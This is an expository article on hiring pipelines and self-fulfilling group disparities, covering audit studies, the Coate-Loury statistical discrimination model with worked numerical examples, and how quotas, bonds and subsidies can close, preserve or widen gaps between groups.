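# Early-stage interventions in hiring pipelines and self-confirming group disparities

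## Hiring pipelines, group gaps and equilibrium

A hiring pipeline is the series of stages a worker passes through to reach a permanent job, typically training, an internship, an interview and then the job itself. A worker who fails at one stage usually cannot enter the next. Gaps between groups, such as those by race or sex, can persist in these pipelines even when the groups start out equally able. Employers who expect little of a group hire few of its members, so they see little evidence that could change their minds. Members of the group have little reason to prepare for jobs they do not expect to get. An early-stage intervention is a rule, subsidy or programme that applies before the permanent hiring decision, often to break this cycle. Some of these measures can close a gap permanently, others work only while they remain in force, and a few can widen the gap.

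### How an early gap reaches the last stage

In a hypothetical pipeline, groups A and B each have 100 trainees, with the same spread of ability. Firms that offer internships take 40 trainees from group A and 20 from group B. Employers with permanent jobs then hire half of the former interns from each group and nobody else, so group A ends up with 20 permanent jobs and group B with 10. An investigator who compares the former interns will correctly find that these employers treat the two groups identically. The whole gap arises at the internship stage. Group-blind hiring, which applies one standard to everyone regardless of group, would change nothing at the last stage, because the employers there already practise it.

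Economists have recently begun to measure how much of a gap at a late hiring stage comes from earlier stages. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) distinguish direct discrimination, where a decision-maker treats people with the same record differently because of their group, from systemic discrimination, where earlier unequal treatment has already made the records differ. They sent fictitious job applications to firms in the US automotive sector and varied only the applicants' names and work experience. Among applicants with no experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points (90%) more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. One line of experience raised the callback rate by 10 points, or 50%. Among applicants with that experience, the racial gap was 4 points.

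An audit of experienced applicants alone would therefore have found fairly little discrimination. To estimate the rest, Bohren and colleagues counted local job openings and asked hiring managers how often a callback turns into a job. They concluded that about half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring came from the first round. They calculated that share from several estimates and did not follow real applicants from one job to the next. They chose automotive firms because an earlier study had found the largest callback gaps there, so the figures probably overstate discrimination in the economy as a whole. The carry-over from the first round was smaller in towns with very few or very many openings than in towns in between, probably because almost nobody gains experience where jobs are scarce and almost everybody does where they are plentiful.

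The same mechanism can work even when the earlier stage is not a job. In a second experiment, the team used a language model to write recommendation letters for identical résumés under male and female names, and the wording of the letters differed. Hiring managers assigned 21% higher wages to male-named applicants with letters written for male names than to female-named applicants with letters written for female names. When both had the same letter, the gap shrank and was no longer significant.

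An experiment gives some reason to doubt that telling employers at the last stage of hiring about unfair exclusion at the first can make up for it. In a 2023 version of the work, Bohren and colleagues asked hiring managers to rate résumés and told them that previous research had found Black applicants less likely to get entry-level jobs than equally qualified white ones. The managers still rated Black-named résumés with the thinner work histories that such treatment produces about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than white-named résumés. When work histories were equal, the difference between the names was small and statistically insignificant. The experiment measured ratings, not actual hires.

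In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court found that Duke Power's policy of requiring a high school diploma for transfers between jobs was discriminatory. The rule was the same for everyone, but it shut out Black employees who could do the work, partly because of discrimination in secondary schools.

### Why an employer would treat equal groups differently

Economic theory offers two main answers. One is taste-based discrimination, described by Gary Becker in 1957, in which employers treat a group worse out of dislike, even at a cost to themselves. Kenneth Arrow later objected that such discrimination should be temporary, because employers without the prejudice would earn more and take over the market. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a reply from models in which finding a job takes time. If some employers refuse to hire a group, its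 members have worse prospects when they turn down an offer, so they accept lower wages. Even unprejudiced employers then have a reason to pay them less, and competition need not drive the prejudiced ones out.

Statistical discrimination means using a person's group to guess a quality that the employer cannot see. It does not require dislike of the group. Two papers from the 1970s founded the theory. Economists often cite them together, but Fang and Moro (2010) stress in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that the two papers differ on where the inequality comes from.

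Edmund Phelps's 1972 model takes some difference between the groups as given. An employer sees an unreliable test score, so it relies partly on the average for the applicant's group. If the averages differ, applicants from different groups with the same score get different offers. If only the reliability of the score differs, high scorers from the group with the less reliable score get lower offers than equally high scorers from the other group, and low scorers get higher ones. Average pay stays equal as long as employers pay people what they expect them to produce. A gap can still open when jobs are few and go to the candidates with the best signals.

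Arrow's 1973 paper explains group disparities without assuming any initial difference between the groups. A worker's productivity depends partly on investment, the effort the worker makes to become qualified before being hired, such as study, practice or developing good work habits. If employers expect few members of a group to be qualified, its members gain less from investing, so fewer invest. This makes the employers' belief self-fulfilling. Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) developed the idea into a model of a single hiring stage, on which much later work builds. Employers in the model choose a standard for each group, the lowest score or signal at which they accept a worker. They set a stricter standard for a group when they are more pessimistic about it.

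### Equilibrium, stability and who gains

An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. It can persist even if it is unfair and wasteful. Suppose few members of group B invest and employers hold them to a strict standard. An employer who relaxes that standard alone will mostly let in unqualified people. A member of group B who invests alone bears the cost and still faces the strict standard.

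Understanding the mechanism does not help a single employer much either. Coate and Loury point out that workers invest before they know which employer they will meet, so one firm's policy has no effect on whether they invest. Employers would have to act together, or a government would have to intervene. The exception is a firm whose workers invest after joining, for example by learning how the firm runs, because it can try different promotion standards and see how its staff respond.

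Whether a temporary measure can have permanent effects depends on whether the current equilibrium is stable, meaning that beliefs and behaviour return to it after a small disturbance. If the unequal equilibrium is stable, the effects of a scheme that slightly raises employers' opinion of group B for a year or two will fade once the scheme ends. To have a lasting effect, the scheme has to move beliefs far enough that normal adjustment carries them towards a better equilibrium. So if a small scheme has no lasting effect, that is only weak evidence about whether a large one would.

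In Coate and Loury's model, moving group B to the equilibrium with more investment is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Group B's members get more of the good jobs, employers meet more qualified applicants, and group A is unaffected. This result depends on assumptions, chiefly that wages are fixed and that the two groups never affect each other. Fang and Moro describe later models without these assumptions, in which wages depend on how many skilled workers there are. More investment by one group then lowers the other group's incentive to invest, and the favoured group may benefit from discrimination. In that case, a measure that ends the gap would make some people worse off, and they could be expected to oppose it.

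### Three sources of a lasting gap

In Arrow's account, group gaps come from employers' beliefs that workers' responses make true. Employers are right about the group as it is now, and wrong only if they think the difference is innate. Bohren and colleagues reproduced this response on a small scale in a laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. Participants chose how much effort to make and were paid by two companies. One company paid one of the groups less for the same effort, while the other treated everyone alike. Participants who expected the unequal pay made less effort, so they earned less from the second company too.

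A gap can also persist between equally qualified groups when employers hold false beliefs that their hiring never tests. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, study firms that learn from past hires how an applicant's visible characteristics relate to skill. With some probability, a large estimation error leads the firms to underrate the minority. As long as they then hire only from the majority, they get no new evidence about the minority, so the error can last indefinitely. Onuchic's survey calls such situations "learning traps."

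The remaining source is a real difference in the cost of becoming qualified. Members of one group may have worse schools, less money or fewer acquaintances in the trade, so fewer of them would invest in qualifications even if every employer held everyone to the same standard. Employers who expect this are right, and changing their beliefs would not close the gap. But the difference in costs may result from past hiring. In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) assume that investment costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation, meaning that only a small share of its members are seen to perform well. In their model, better outcomes for one generation therefore lower the costs for the next.

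Hiring members of groups A and B at random would, in principle, help to tell these cases apart. If the employer's low opinion of group B was an untested error, the two sets of workers would do equally well. If it was self-fulfilling, the workers from group B would do worse, but the gap would disappear among later entrants who had grown up expecting equal standards. If costs differ between the groups, the workers from group B would also do worse, and equal standards alone would not close the gap among later entrants. Real labour markets probably contain all three cases, along with some plain dislike, which makes it hard to predict the effect of any single measure.

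The term "self-confirming" also causes confusion, because writers use it both for beliefs that come true and for errors that nobody tests. Coate and Loury call employers' beliefs self-confirming when workers respond by becoming qualified at exactly the rate the employers expected, and *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes unequal outcomes in that model as "asymmetric self-confirming equilibria". In game theory, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines the phrase more broadly, requiring players' beliefs to match everything they observe but allowing them to be wrong about what they never observe. It is clearer to call the beliefs in Coate and Loury's case self-fulfilling and to keep "self-confirming equilibrium" for the game theorists' concept.

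### The measures

Governments, schools and firms can intervene before the permanent hiring decision in several ways:

- Representation rules require an employer to accept groups in proportion to their numbers. Computer scientists call this statistical parity. Its attraction for a regulator is practical: an outsider can count who got in, but can rarely see the scores and impressions behind each decision, and so cannot easily enforce group-blind hiring.
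- Subsidies to workers lower the cost of investment or raise its reward. Free training is the obvious example.
- Subsidies to employers pay firms to take on people whom they would otherwise pass over.
- Admission rules settle who gets a place at a school, college or training course. They can also affect what a diploma tells an employer about the person who holds it.
- Interview shortlists with a group requirement oblige the employer to consider certain candidates but leave the final choice free.
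- Trial hires, including internships and short contracts, let an employer watch someone work before making a longer commitment.

Trial hires, training subsidies and representation rules act on different parts of the problem. A trial hire produces evidence that can test a false belief. If the belief is self-fulfilling, however, the trial may only confirm it unless workers hear of the opportunity early enough to prepare. A training subsidy helps with costs, but it will achieve less than hoped if employers keep ignoring the people it trains. A representation rule guarantees entry, but easier entry may give people either more or less reason to prepare.

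### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical models show which outcomes are possible under stated assumptions, and why. Only they can be used to trace all of a measure's consequences, including those that take a generation. Their weakness is that they often allow several outcomes. Fang and Moro report that in models with self-fulfilling stereotypes, an unequal outcome typically remains possible even after employers have met a policy's requirements. The models also rarely explain why one group rather than another is disadvantaged, so that explanation mostly has to come from history.

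Laboratory experiments can help where theory leaves the outcome open. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, studied Coate and Loury's model in the laboratory because, in theory, affirmative action could equally plausibly remove a negative stereotype or leave it in place. An experimenter can make the groups identical, which is impossible in a real labour market, and can observe how beliefs and investment change from round to round. However, the setting is artificial, since participants invest only a few minutes and a little money, whereas a real investment may take years.

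Randomised trials offer an internship, a course or a subsidised job to some people and not to similar others, so a later difference between them is an effect of the offer. Most trials measure the effect on individuals, though, while a gap between groups depends on the whole market. Participants may gain jobs at the expense of people outside the programme (displacement), and their gain then overstates the gain to the group. A trial with a few hundred places is also unlikely to change what employers believe about a group or what its younger members expect, which are the changes that would let a temporary measure have a permanent effect. Experiments with fictitious applications are narrower still, since they record only how employers respond at one stage of hiring.

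Observational studies of real workplaces cover many people over long periods, and they can show what happens after an employer or a government withdraws a policy. However, it is hard to work out what would have happened otherwise, because employers who adopt a measure may differ from those who do not, and other things change in the same years. Researchers usually try to make comparisons fair by comparing workers with the same experience, but if an earlier employer's discrimination determined who got that experience, adjusting for it hides that part of the gap.

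## Theory: how equal groups become unequal in a single hiring stage

In Arrow's 1973 model of self-fulfilling beliefs, employers pay the two groups different wages for the same work, which flagrantly violates equal-employment laws and is fairly easy to detect. Coate and Loury therefore kept pay equal and had employers discriminate in who gets the better job, which is harder for outsiders to check. Their baseline model, without any quota or subsidy, shows how a gap can arise and last between groups that start out the same.

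### The order of moves

Many identical employers face a larger population of workers, who belong to group A or group B. Each employer has good jobs and ordinary jobs. Anyone can do an ordinary job, but only a qualified worker can do a good one, and every worker would like a good job. Workers become qualified by investing beforehand. The cost of investing varies from person to person, but its distribution is the same in both groups.

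Each worker knows their own cost of investing and decides whether to invest. Workers are then randomly matched with employers. An employer sees a worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test score, an interview impression or performance in a junior post, but cannot see whether the worker invested. The employer then decides who gets the good job, which is a promotion decision if the signal comes from a junior post. A worker who gets the good job gains w, qualified or not. The employer gains from a qualified worker in that job and loses from an unqualified one. Coate and Loury set the value of the ordinary job at zero for both sides.

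### The employer's standard

Employers start with a belief π, the share of a group's members that they think are qualified. Suppose a worker has score θ. Let q(θ) be how common that score is among qualified workers and u(θ) how common it is among unqualified ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that this worker is qualified:

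π × q(θ) / [π × q(θ) + (1 − π) × u(θ)]

Two workers with the same score therefore get different assessments if the employer holds different beliefs about their groups. The employer offers the good job when the expected gain at least covers the expected loss:

π × q(θ) × gain ≥ (1 − π) × u(θ) × loss

Coate and Loury assume that higher scores are relatively more common among qualified workers, so the employer's rule is a cut-off score. This standard, S(π), rises as the employer becomes more pessimistic about the group.

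### The worker's reason to invest

A worker who expects to face a standard s compares the chance of meeting it with and without investing. Let U(s) be the share of unqualified workers who score below s, and Q(s) the share of qualified workers who do. The benefit of investing is then

V(s) = w × [U(s) − Q(s)]

This benefit is zero if the standard is so low that everyone meets it or so high that nobody can. In between, it rises to a single peak and then falls. It peaks when the standard is set at the score that is equally common among qualified and unqualified workers. So an employer can discourage investment by being too lenient as well as too strict, which matters once a government imposes a quota.

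Workers invest if their cost is no more than the benefit. If G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is at most c, then a share G(V(s)) of the group invests. An equilibrium is a belief that this response makes true:

π = G(V(S(π)))

In words, the share of a group that employers believe is qualified equals the share that invests when facing the standard that belief produces. The equation holds for each group separately. The two groups can differ only if it has more than one solution and the groups have settled at different ones.

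### Two curves and their crossings

Coate and Loury plot the hiring standard on the horizontal axis and the share of workers who are qualified on the vertical axis. One curve shows the standard employers choose for each belief about that share. It slopes downwards because employers who expect more workers to be qualified set lower standards. The other curve is hump-shaped and shows the share of workers who invest in becoming qualified at each standard. Equilibria lie where the curves cross.

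The employers' curve slopes downward and the workers' curve is hump-shaped, so they can easily cross more than once. If the workers' curve rises above the employers' curve at any standard, they cross at least twice at points where some workers invest. This happens whenever the good job is valuable enough to workers, or the employer's gain from a qualified worker is large enough relative to the loss from an unqualified one. The curves also cross at a point where nobody invests, if investing costs everyone something and no score is high enough to prove a worker qualified. Employers who believe that nobody in the group is qualified then turn everyone down, so nobody has a reason to invest.

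A crossing is stable if the market returns to it after employers slightly misjudge a group. Employers set their standard according to the mistaken belief, workers respond, employers revise their belief to match the share who invested, and the process repeats. These steps lead back to the crossing if the employers' curve is steeper there than the workers' curve. Unstable crossings are a poor explanation for a long-lasting gap, because a small error would end it. Coate and Loury acknowledge that their general assumptions guarantee stability only for the crossing where nobody invests. Their general theorem therefore does not quite establish that a lasting gap can arise between two groups that both contain qualified workers, but their example with a simple test does.

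### A test with three results

The test in the example has three possible results. Only qualified workers pass, only unqualified workers fail, and either kind can get an unclear result. Suppose 40% of qualified workers pass and 60% get an unclear result, while 80% of unqualified workers fail and 20% get an unclear result. Suppose also that the good job is worth 0.8 to a worker, that investment costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the employer gains 1 from a qualified worker and loses 2 from an unqualified one.

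Employers hire workers who pass and reject those who fail, so they only have to decide what to do about unclear results. Hiring an unqualified worker loses them twice as much as hiring a qualified one gains, so they break even when two thirds of the workers with unclear results are qualified. This happens when 40% of a group is qualified, because 24 qualified and 12 unqualified workers in every 100 then have unclear results. Employers therefore accept unclear results from a group only if they believe that at least 40% of it is qualified.

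If employers accept unclear results, a worker who invests always gets the good job, and one who does not invest gets it 20% of the time. Investing raises the chance by 80 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 64% of the group invests. If employers refuse unclear results, an investor gets the job 40% of the time and a non-investor never does. Investing is then worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so 32% invest. Since 64% is above the 40% threshold and 32% is below it, each policy leads to an investment rate that justifies it.

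Now let employers accept unclear results from group A and refuse them from group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who invest | 64% | 32% |
| Share who get the good job | 71% | 13% |
| Qualified workers who miss the good job | 0% | 60% |
| Employer's gain per 100 workers | 49.6 | 12.8 |

Group A has twice as many qualified workers as group B but more than five times as many people in good jobs. The gap in jobs is larger because employers turn down most of the members of group B who invested. Employers and every member of group B would do better if group B were treated like group A. Even those who would never invest would gain, because a fifth of them would get an unclear result and be hired.

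In this example, raising employers' belief about group B has no lasting effect if the belief stays below 40%. If employers thought that 39% of group B was qualified, they would still reject its unclear results, 32% would still invest, and the belief would fall back to 32%. If they thought the figure was 41%, they would accept the unclear results, 64% of the next cohort would invest, and the belief would settle at 64%. There is a third equilibrium at exactly 40%, where employers are indifferent and accept one unclear result in four, but any small error would end it.

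With the other numbers unchanged, both outcomes are possible as long as the good job is worth at least 0.5 and less than 1. Below 0.5, too few workers invest even when employers are lenient, while at 1 or above, enough invest even when employers are strict, so the bad equilibrium disappears. The result therefore does not require finely tuned numbers, but it does not hold in every labour market.

### Why one employer cannot end the gap

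If an employer understands all of this and starts to accept unclear results from group B, its gain from the group drops from 12.8 to 4.8 per 100 members it meets. Of those 100, about 19 qualified and 14 unqualified members have unclear results, and hiring all of them brings in 19.2 and loses 27.2. Group B's investment stays at 32%, because its members chose whether to invest without knowing which employer they would meet.

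Joint action by employers could succeed. If a quarter of them accepted unclear results and workers knew it, investing would be worth 0.40 to members of group B, and 40% of them would invest. If slightly more than a quarter did so, accepting unclear results would become profitable for every employer, and the rest would probably follow. If fewer did, those employers would lose money for as long as they continued. The threshold of a quarter depends on the numbers in this example.

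Competition does not obviously help either, because these employers are making no mistake that a rival with the same tests and contracts could exploit. Coate and Loury leave open what would happen if employers began with different beliefs and workers had some choice about where to apply. A lenient employer might then attract people who had invested because of its reputation. Coate and Loury also assume that the law stops employers from paying group A more or refusing to deal with group B. Without such a law, employers would be tempted to do both, since in the example a member of group A is worth almost four times as much to them as a member of group B.

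A year before Coate and Loury's paper, Foster and Vohra (1992) made a similar argument in *An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action*. Their two classes of workers are alike except for their labels. Employers choose whom to hire, and workers choose whether to train. In one equilibrium employers discriminate, and moving to another without discrimination would be a Pareto improvement. Foster and Vohra argued for affirmative action on this basis, which is attractive because it does not require anyone to be prejudiced or to give anything up. Loury responded in the same journal with *Comment on the Article by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra* (1992), and Foster and Vohra replied in *Response to Comments* (1992).

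However, a government can know that a better equilibrium exists without knowing which rule would lead to it. Coate and Loury's 1993 paper is largely about this problem, and they found that a quota can end employers' low opinion of group B, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

### Could a different contract end it?

Both models assume a simple form of employment in which an unqualified worker who gets the good job keeps its full benefit. In the University of Pennsylvania working paper *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch*, Ryoo (1995) argues that employers and workers could do better with a contract in which the worker posts a bond, a deposit that the firm keeps if the worker turns out to be unqualified. In Ryoo's view, such a contract can eliminate the discriminatory equilibria.

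In the three-result example, an unqualified worker would lose by taking the good job if the bond were larger than 0.8, so only qualified workers would accept it. The firm could offer the job to anyone who posted the bond and ignore both score and group. Investing would then be worth the full 0.8, and 80% of each group would invest, which is more than in the better of the two original equilibria.

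The bond also weakens the argument that a single employer is powerless. In the bad equilibrium, 19 out of every 100 members of group B are qualified people whom employers turn down. A firm that asked for a bond could hire them without also hiring the 14 unqualified workers with the same test result. It would make money even before anyone in group B changed their behaviour, so its rivals would have good reason to copy it. Fang and Moro notice a related problem in Arrow's original model. In that model, a worker in the skilled job earns nothing if the firm finds them to be unskilled, while the unskilled job pays a wage, so no unskilled worker should agree to take the skilled job.

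The damage this does depends mainly on whether a firm can later find out which of its workers were unqualified. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, concede that their model would have a single, non-discriminatory equilibrium if firms could pay each worker the value of what he or she produced. They assume instead that a firm sees its total output but not each person's contribution, an assumption they call "admittedly crude". It seems reasonable for much team work but not for, say, sales on commission.

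Even where individual failures are visible, a bond requires workers to have money or credit, and a disadvantaged group probably has less of both. It also works only if firms don't invent failures to keep the deposit. A probationary period on low pay may serve a similar purpose without an upfront payment, since the worker gives up earnings instead.

Assuming that firms learn nothing about their workers does not answer the objection. In Coate and Loury's account employers' beliefs come from experience, so employers must at least discover how often members of each group succeed. The model is most convincing where firms know a group's success rate well but cannot prove an individual's failure well enough to base a contract on it. Many jobs are probably like that, though not all.

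Ryoo's solution is to assume that workers do not know their own ability, which leaves "no room for a contractual improvement". But the gap in that model begins with employers who wrongly think that group B is less able. The model therefore loses the most distinctive feature of Coate and Loury's result, that the gap can persist without anybody being mistaken.

### When the groups share one labour market

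The equation for group B in Coate and Loury's model contains nothing about group A, so the two groups' outcomes are independent. Moro and Norman regard this as a serious weakness. They argue that if group B's success did not harm group A, laws that kept Black workers out of certain professions in the segregated United States or in South Africa under apartheid would not have benefited the people who imposed them. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because plain dislike could also explain such laws.

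Moro and Norman keep the noisy signal and the costly investment but let firms compete for workers on wages. If total output is the sum of skilled and unskilled work, the groups remain independent, and the gap still arises because group B and its employers fail to settle on the better equilibrium. The groups become interdependent when the two kinds of work complement each other, so that each is more productive when there is more of the other.

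In that case, if more members of group A invest, more qualified people hold skilled jobs. An extra skilled worker then adds less to output and an extra unskilled worker adds more, so skilled pay falls and unskilled pay rises. This reduces the gain from investing for both groups. But members of group A may also benefit, because employers trust a good score from group A more when more of its members are qualified, and they pay more for it.

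Discrimination can then arise even if there is only one equilibrium in which employers treat the groups alike. Group B's members cannot escape it by investing more, even if employers also expect more of them, because group A's behaviour has reduced the return on their investment. Group A would have to change its behaviour too, and it would lose by doing so. Moro and Norman prove that the favoured group is always better off under discrimination when there is only one equal-treatment equilibrium.

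In a numerical example, the two groups are the same size, the test is right two times out of three, and a small share of workers would invest even without a reward. Under equal treatment, 26.9% of all workers invest, and the average worker's payoff, wages less investment costs, is 0.320. In the discriminatory equilibrium, 54.8% of group A and 10% of group B invest, and everyone in group B does unskilled work. The average payoff is 0.416 in group A and 0.309 in group B, so compared with equal treatment, group A gains 30% and group B loses about 3%.

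The average over both groups is therefore higher with discrimination, at about 0.36. Moro and Norman explain that specialisation reduces the number of people whom firms place in the wrong job. This is one example with convenient numbers, and others could turn out differently, but it shows that Foster and Vohra's argument that ending discrimination leaves nobody worse off does not hold in every labour market.

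Employers may not want to end a gap either. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022) examines an employer for whom attention to workers takes effort. Treating everyone impartially can leave all workers with weak incentives, and the employer may then strictly prefer the discriminatory equilibrium. This happens when attention takes a moderate amount of effort, so making careful assessment easier could either increase or reduce discrimination.

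In *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020), the groups are linked through job search. Identical groups can again end up in different occupations, and an equal outcome that was stable may become unstable once employers can tell the groups apart. If that is right, it would not always be safe to withdraw a measure that had made the groups equal.

The relative size of the groups matters too. Moro and Norman varied only group A's share of the workforce in their example. When the share is below about 21%, firms are so short of skilled workers that they would give skilled jobs to members of group B even if those workers were unlikely to be qualified. More of group B would then invest, and the discriminatory equilibrium would collapse. But group A also gains most from keeping skilled jobs to itself when it is small. Moro and Norman suggest that a small ruling group would therefore need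 something like apartheid legislation. When group A's share is larger, the market in their example can sustain the gap without any law.

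## Theory: quotas and subsidies in the single-stage model

No small employer can end the gap alone, so Coate and Loury asked what a government could do. The simplest remedy is to make employers hold both groups to the same standard, which would close the gap by giving both groups the same reason to invest. Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because it is hard to enforce; an outsider would struggle to tell, for example, whether a university had applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. They instead studied a quota that requires employers to give good jobs to the same share of each group.

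### When a quota must end the gap

Under a quota, workers still invest if the standard they face makes it worthwhile, but employers can no longer choose the two groups' standards separately. Employers who think equally well of both groups would treat them alike even without a quota, so every equilibrium in which the groups are equal remains an equilibrium under the quota. If the quota eliminates every unequal equilibrium, a temporary quota has a permanent effect, because employers have no reason to change their behaviour when it ends.

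Coate and Loury give a condition that guarantees this. Suppose a group faces the standard s, and the share G(V(s)) of its members invests in response. The share of the group that then gets the good job is

ρ(s) = G(V(s)) × [1 − Q(s)] + [1 − G(V(s))] × [1 − U(s)]

In any equilibrium under the quota, ρ must be the same for both groups. If ρ always falls as the standard rises, the two groups can have the same ρ only if they face the same standard, and then they also invest equally.

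A higher standard excludes more people at any given level of skill, which lowers ρ. If the standard was very lenient, raising it also encourages more people to invest, which raises ρ. Where the effect on investment is larger, a lenient standard and a stricter one can produce the same share of good jobs, so employers can meet the quota while treating the groups differently.

As a rough rule, Coate and Loury conclude that a quota will end the stereotype if scores reveal little about who has invested, or if investing would not be worthwhile for the average worker even under the standard that rewards it most. If costs are uniformly distributed upwards from zero, it is enough that the lowest score is less than twice as common among unqualified workers as among qualified ones, or that the largest possible benefit of investing is below the average cost. The quota is therefore safest where tests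 are poor or the job is hardly worth preparing for, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use it in skilled work.

A quota could also equalize employers' opinions of the two groups by lowering their opinion of group A instead of raising their opinion of group B. Coate and Loury note that both groups might then be worse off.

### The patronising equilibrium

The example with three test results does not meet the condition. The largest possible benefit of investing is 0.64 and the average cost is 0.5. Before the quota, employers reject group B applicants with unclear results, and 71.2% of group A and 12.8% of group B get good jobs.

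To comply with a quota, employers can start by accepting all of group B's unclear results, which brings its share of good jobs to 45.6%. They can close the rest of the gap either by accepting members of group B who failed the test, at a loss of 2 each, or by turning away members of group A with unclear results, at an average loss of 0.53 each. The first loss is almost four times the second, but if group B is small, employers need to accept only a few failing candidates to equalise the shares. In this example, they prefer that option if group B makes up less than about 21% of workers.

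Suppose it does. At first employers accept 47% of group B's failing candidates. A member of group B who invests is certain of the good job, but one who does not invest now has a 58% chance of it. Only 34% of the next cohort invests. Employers then need slightly fewer failing candidates to fill the quota, so the reward for investing rises a little, and the process settles after several cohorts:

| | Group A | Group B before the quota | Group B under the quota |
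|---|---|---|---|
| Share who invest | 64% | 32% | 36% |
| Share who get the good job | 71.2% | 12.8% | 71.2% |
| Unqualified share of those in good jobs | 10% | 0% | 49% |
| Employer's gain per 100 workers | 49.6 | 12.8 | −34.4 |
| Average worker's gain, less investment costs | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the last column, employers accept 43.75% of group B's failing candidates. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Employers hold the group they think less able to a lower standard, which gives its members less reason to invest and so confirms the employers' belief.

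While the quota lasts, members of group B are better off on average than those of group A, because they get as many good jobs and spend less on becoming qualified. Employers bear the cost. But only 36% of group B is qualified, which is below the 40% employers require to accept unclear results voluntarily. If the government lifts the quota, employers go back to refusing unclear results from group B, and the share of the group that invests falls back to 32%.

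The quota also allows an equilibrium in which 64% of each group invests, but this equilibrium is unstable when group B is small. If employers believed that 63% of group B was qualified, they would accept a few of its failing candidates to fill the quota. Then 62.3% of group B's next cohort would invest, and the share would keep falling until it reached 36%. Without a quota, the same mistake would correct itself in one cohort. So keeping a quota as a safeguard after the groups have become equal could do harm.

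### How much depends on the numbers

Coate and Loury's general theorem says that whenever ρ rises with the standard over some range, patronising equilibria exist for some values of the wage, the employers' payoffs and the group's size. It does not say that they are likely. In the example, changing only the value of the good job to a worker produces four different results:

| Value of the good job | Group A invests | Group B before | Group B under the quota | Group B after the quota ends | Largest group B for which employers accept failing candidates |
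|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 24% | 48% | 48% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 28% | 44% | 56% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 36% | 32% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 36% | 28% | 36% | 25% |

At 0.6 the quota ends the gap, as the condition implies. At 0.7 a gap remains while the quota is in force, but group B's investment passes 40% after four cohorts, and the gap then closes if the government lifts the quota. If the government lifted it after three cohorts, group B's investment would fall back to 28%. At 0.9 the quota makes group B less qualified than it was before. Patronising does more harm when the job is more attractive because group A invests more, so employers have to lower the standard for group B further to match group A's share of good jobs.

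The size of group B matters as much. If it makes up 30% of workers and the job is worth 0.8, employers would rather turn away some of group A's unclear results than accept failing candidates from group B. Under the quota, they at first accept all of group B's unclear results and 44% of group A's. In the next cohort, 64% of group B and 46% of group A invest, so the gap briefly reverses. It then shrinks with each cohort until both groups settle at 64%, which leaves group A only temporarily worse off.

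A less demanding quota can also succeed where full parity fails. Suppose group B is small and its members only have to get good jobs at 80% of group A's rate. Employers then accept about 21% of group B's failing candidates instead of 47%, and 51% of its next cohort invests. At that investment rate, employers willingly accept group B candidates with unclear results, so the quota no longer constrains them. In this example, group B can get stuck below group A only if the quota requires more than about 97% of group A's rate.

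This fits a result that Fang and Moro report from Coate and Loury's companion paper, *Antidiscrimination Enforcement and the Problem of Patronization* (1993). In that paper's model, employers also dislike group B, and raising targets gradually may be more likely to remove the gap than demanding immediate proportional representation. The patronising equilibrium seems to be mainly an argument against strict quotas for small groups, and a weaker one against quotas in general.

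A modest quota can do harm, though, when the groups really differ. Suppose group B has higher investment costs, perhaps because of worse schools, and employers have no self-fulfilling stereotype about it. If both groups already face standards below the level that best rewards investing, a slight push towards equal shares lowers group B's standard and raises group A's. Group B then invests less and group A more, so the gap in jobs narrows while the gap in skills widens. If both standards start above that level, the same push narrows both gaps.

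### Subsidies to workers and to employers

Coate and Loury compare the quota with two subsidies that a government could pay if it knew only who got which job. One is a bonus paid to each member of group B who gets a good job. The other is paid to the employer for each member of group B it assigns to a good job.

A worker bonus makes the job more valuable, so it raises the reward for investing even if employers stay strict. In the example, the bonus has to exceed 0.2, a quarter of the value of the job, to change the employers' standard. Under the strict standard, investing raises a group B member's chance of a good job by 40 percentage points, so with a bonus of 0.2 it is worth 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40. With a larger bonus, over 40% of group B invests, and employers start to accept the group's unclear results. The government can then stop the bonus, and 64% of group B will continue to invest. A bonus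 of 0.15 raises investment only to 38%, so employers stay strict and investment returns to 32% when the payments end.

An employer subsidy has to cover the average loss from hiring group B applicants with unclear test results. When 32% of the group is qualified, that loss is about 0.24 per hire, or about 12% of the loss of 2 from an unqualified hire. A smaller subsidy only pays employers for hiring applicants who passed the test, whom they would have hired anyway. With a subsidy between 0.24 and 2, employers also accept applicants with unclear results, 64% of the next cohort invests, and the subsidy can end. Above 2, employers profit even from hiring applicants who fail, so they accept all of group B and nobody in it invests.

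The employer subsidy has a wide safe range here because the test has only three results, so there is no standard between accepting unclear results and accepting failures. With finely graded scores, each increase in the subsidy lowers the standard a little more. Once the standard falls below the one that best rewards investing, further increases in the subsidy reduce investment.

An employer subsidy may be unable to make the groups equal while it is being paid. Suppose group A's standard is already below the one that best rewards investing, and employers come to think group B equally qualified. Since they earn extra for each member of group B they hire, they would set a lower standard for group B than for group A. Fewer members of group B would then invest, so the group would not be equally qualified. A very large subsidy can leave employers with a worse opinion of group B than they had before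 it. But a moderate one might raise group B's investment far enough for the remaining gap to close on its own once the subsidy ends, as a quota does in the example when the job is worth 0.7.

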